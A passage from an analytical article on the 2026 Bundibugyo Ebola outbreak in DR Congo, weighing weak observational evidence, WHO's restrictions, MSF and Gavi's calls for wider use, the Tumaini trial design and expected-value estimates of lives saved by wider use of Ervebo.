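| Death rate without protection | Chance that all nine survive |
|---|---|
| 20% (138 deaths in 695 confirmed cases by 13 June) | 13% |
| 24% (242 deaths in about 1,000 cases by 24 June) | 8% |
| 40% (the 2007 outbreak) | 1% |
| 49% (the 2026 outbreak by 30 November) | 0.2% |

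The June death rates were almost certainly too low, because many confirmed patients in a growing outbreak have only just fallen ill and some will die later. By 7 August the death rate had reached 46%. If all nine patients had fully recovered when the count was made, the two lower rows of the table are the fair comparison, and chance is a poor explanation. If some were still ill on 24 June, the upper rows are a better comparison.

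Missing records are a better explanation than luck. Most of the vaccination histories came from interviews with patients and from case forms. A survivor can mention a vaccination from 2019, but a dead patient's relatives may not know about it, and staff may record the person as unvaccinated. Suppose 18 vaccinated people caught the virus and nine of them died. If staff had a 90% chance of missing the vaccination in each death, there would be a 39% chance that the records showed no vaccinated deaths. If they had a 50% chance of missing it, that would fall to 0.2%. Missing records could therefore explain the result alone only if staff missed vaccinations much more often among the dead than among survivors.

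The nine may also have been likely to survive anyway. About 55,000 frontline workers in the two worst-affected provinces had received Ervebo in preventive campaigns, and health workers tend to be of working age, recognise the symptoms and know where to get treatment. If only 25% of such patients would die without a working vaccine, nine survivors would imply about three deaths. If staff missed half of all vaccinations among the dead, they would have a one in eight chance of missing all three. Together, these two moderate biases can produce the result even if the vaccine gives no protection.

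Kuppalli and colleagues also describe eight health workers at a hospital in Mongbwalu who fell ill after a pregnant patient's operation in April. All three vaccinated workers survived, and all five unvaccinated workers died. If vaccination made no difference, the chance that the three survivors would be the three vaccinated workers is 1 in 56. However, no laboratory confirmed that these workers had the virus, and people are more likely to report clusters with a striking pattern.

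Kuppalli and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems and treat the observations as a reason for further study, which seems right. The reports are some evidence that Ervebo prevents deaths, but a careful check of the vaccination records could easily reverse their findings.

### Why WHO restricted the vaccine

In May, WHO rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. Its reasons, which the guideline database BIGG-REC reproduces, mostly concerned what would happen if Ervebo failed. Vaccinated people might believe they were protected and neglect measures known to work, such as isolating patients and burying the dead safely. If they then fell ill, communities might lose confidence in Ebola vaccines generally.

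That last risk is serious in a region where Ebola virus also causes outbreaks. Ervebo works very well against that virus, but if people saw it fail against Bundibugyo virus in 2026, they might refuse it in the next Ebola virus outbreak. There is a precedent in the Philippines, where confidence in vaccines collapsed after the Dengvaxia announcement. People could lose confidence in Ervebo even if it prevents deaths. A vaccine that halves the death rate but does not prevent illness would leave many vaccinated people sick, and their neighbours would see the illnesses but not the deaths prevented.

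WHO also worried that few teams can run a randomised trial in an Ebola outbreak, and in May it wanted to reserve them for vaccines made for Bundibugyo virus. If Ervebo became freely available, contacts would have less reason to join a trial in which they might have to wait for a vaccine. Widespread use would also complicate tests of the newer vaccines, because many participants might already have partial protection.

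### The case for wider use

People who want to use Ervebo more widely argue that its safety is well established, doses are available and the disease kills about half of its confirmed patients, though they do not claim to know that the vaccine works against Bundibugyo. Guideline Central's *ZAIRE EBOLAVIRUS (STRAIN KIKWIT-95) ENVELOPE GLYCOPROTEIN (ERVEBO) Drug Information* reports that 18,616 people were vaccinated in trials, including 609 children, and health workers in Africa have given the vaccine to hundreds of thousands more. WHO's experts agreed unanimously that using it in a trial raised no safety concerns.

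Gavi, an alliance that funds vaccines for poorer countries, pays for the Ervebo stockpile. On 18 August its chief executive wrote in *The Ebola situation is grave* (Nishtar, 2026) that 440,000 doses were ready and that the Congolese government had asked to use them. She accepted that Ervebo might not stop transmission, but thought it could save lives until a better vaccine arrived. She wanted WHO to work out how emergency use could run alongside the trials.

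On 9 November, MSF went further and called for an end to the rule tying Ervebo to research protocols, in Epicentre's *Waiting Is Not an Option*. Frontline workers could get the vaccine only through cumbersome procedures, and most contacts of patients only by joining a trial with strict entry requirements. MSF expected trials to reach only a small fraction of the people who might benefit. Children under 12 faced an even longer wait for the newer vaccines, whereas Ervebo is licensed from the age of one.

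MSF supports trials. It helps run Tumaini and pays for its own part in it. In September, MSF and the health ministry also launched a study that vaccinates frontline workers. MSF argues that people outside the trial should not have to wait for its results.

Kuppalli and colleagues made a narrower proposal in July, to vaccinate health workers first, with informed consent and careful follow-up, and consider household contacts later. Health workers face the highest exposure and are easy to follow up. They would also gain protection against Ebola virus, which circulates in the same region, even if Ervebo did nothing against Bundibugyo virus. They call this a "no-regret" approach, which is too strong for contacts and the wider public, because a failed vaccine could damage trust and waste staff time.

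By autumn, the two sides nearly agreed about health workers. WHO allowed observational studies and had supported sending 50,000 doses for frontline staff, which is most of what the July comment called for. The two sides still disagree about patients' contacts and other people in affected communities, whom no trial will reach.

### What Tumaini can show

DR Congo's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead the trial. CEPI's *Final preparations underway for pivotal Phase 2/3 Bundibugyo vaccine trial* (2026) describes it as an adaptive platform trial, like RECOVERY but for vaccines. Teams enrol the contacts of people with confirmed infections, as teams did in Guinea. Ervebo was the first vaccine to enter the trial.

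A vaccine made by the University of Oxford and the Serum Institute of India joined the trial on 30 November, and one from Moderna was due to follow soon. According to CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026), the Serum Institute has already made about 620,000 doses of the Oxford vaccine, so there would be no long wait for supplies if it works. The Oxford vaccine uses the same technology as AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine. Even if it caused clots at the same rate, about 20 per million first doses, that risk would be small for contacts of a Bundibugyo patient compared with their risk from the virus.

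CEPI's description leaves out what the control arm receives, which will determine what researchers can learn from the trial. If some rings get Ervebo at once and others get it three weeks later, as in Guinea, researchers can test whether it is better than no vaccine. If every ring gets one of the three vaccines immediately, researchers can only compare the vaccines with each other, as PALM did with treatments, and can't tell whether Ervebo is worth giving.

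Unlike the Sudan virus trial in Uganda, Tumaini is unlikely to run out of cases. There were about 450 new cases a week between 21 October and 30 November. If teams formed rings as often as in Guinea, the roughly 800 cases that a ring trial needs would occur in about two weeks. Enrolment will be slower than that because the trial began in a single city and, as Nishtar noted in August, 70% of new patients were not on any list of contacts. Even at a tenth of the Guinea rate, it would take about four months.

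Detecting an effect on deaths alone would take much longer. About 0.5% of eligible people in Guinea's delayed rings fell ill after the tenth day. If the same share fell ill in DR Congo and 49% of them died, a trial would need about 37,000 people to reliably detect a halving of deaths, and more to allow for clustering of cases. The trial's initial allocation was 20,000 doses of Ervebo. It could therefore show that Ervebo does little to prevent illness without showing whether it prevents deaths, the benefit WHO's experts thought more likely.

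### Would wider use save lives?

The expected-value formula from earlier needs one more term here, the share of future victims whom vaccinators would reach in time. If 30% of patients are known contacts and teams vaccinate a third of those early enough, the share is 10%. Suppose there is a 40% chance that Ervebo works and that, if it does, it halves deaths among the people who receive it. About 245 people a week died between 21 October and 30 November. Suppose this continues for the 12 weeks it takes to get a result:

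0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 245 × 12 = 59 lives

This is only 2% of the 2,940 people expected to die in those weeks. On the same assumptions, wider use from late May to late October would have saved about 90 people. Both estimates are rough, because the 40% is a guess and the 10% is only slightly more reliable. If vaccinators could reach 30% of future victims, perhaps by vaccinating everyone in the worst-affected districts, the vaccine would save about 176 people over 12 weeks.

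Side effects are unlikely to outweigh even the smaller gain. If Ervebo killed one in a million recipients, vaccinating 400,000 people would cause an expected 0.4 deaths. By the rule of three, the trials alone could rule out only death rates above about one in 6,200, which would still allow up to 64 deaths among those 400,000 people. But more than 300,000 people in the affected regions had already received the vaccine, and a death rate that high would probably have been noticed.

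Other effects could reverse the answer more easily:

- Vaccination could take staff away from finding and isolating patients. If this raised deaths in the whole outbreak by 2%, it would cancel the gain. Deccan Chronicle's *First Human Testing Begins for Bundibugyo Ebola Vaccine* reports that finding cases quickly and tracing their contacts would prevent more deaths than ring vaccination with the existing vaccine.
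- Vaccinated people could become careless. If this made them 25% more likely to catch the virus, they would be no better off on average, and they would infect more of their relatives.
- Wider use could delay the results for the newer vaccines. Suppose one of these has a 50% chance of working and would prevent 80% of deaths among the people it reached. Each week of delay would then lose about five more lives than Ervebo saved, so a 12-week delay would cancel the gain. If the newer vaccine also blocked transmission and so saved twice as many people, a four-week delay would be enough.

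MSF's point about how many people are dying does not settle the matter because, as in the earlier example, the number of weekly deaths does not change how long a delay would have to be to cancel the gain. Its point about how few people the trial can reach is more persuasive. Where Tumaini has no teams, giving Ervebo to contacts takes no participants from the trial, and the main remaining question is whether vaccinators can do this without slowing the search for new cases.

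The decision is easiest for health workers. If they account for 5% of deaths and nearly all of them receive Ervebo, vaccinating them can be expected to save about 29 lives over 12 weeks, half as many as the wider campaign, with perhaps an eighth of the doses. Vaccinating them at work takes little time from contact tracing, and few of them would otherwise have joined the trial as contacts. They can also understand better than most people that the vaccine may not protect them, although they might still become careless with protective equipment.

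### Results that would settle it

Tumaini had reported no efficacy result by early December. If it shows that Ervebo clearly reduces illness, there will be little reason to withhold the vaccine from contacts anywhere, at least until a newer vaccine does better. If it shows little or no effect on illness, the debate will shift to whether the vaccine reduces deaths.

Researchers might be able to answer that question sooner from existing patients. They would need about 60 vaccinated and 60 unvaccinated patients to reliably distinguish a death rate of 25% from one of 49%. In June, nine of about 1,000 confirmed patients had been vaccinated. At the same ratio, the 12,100 cases by the end of November would include about 109 vaccinated patients. In June, Filovirus CORC had recommended a study of previously vaccinated people as a priority.

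Such a study would need to use vaccination registers instead of patients' memories, and researchers would have to check the records of the dead as carefully as those of survivors. They would also have to compare people of similar age who reached treatment equally early. A large difference in deaths that remained after these steps would greatly strengthen MSF's case. Finding no difference would be harder to interpret. Some of these people received Ervebo more than five years ago, so its protection may have faded, and a fresh dose might still help.
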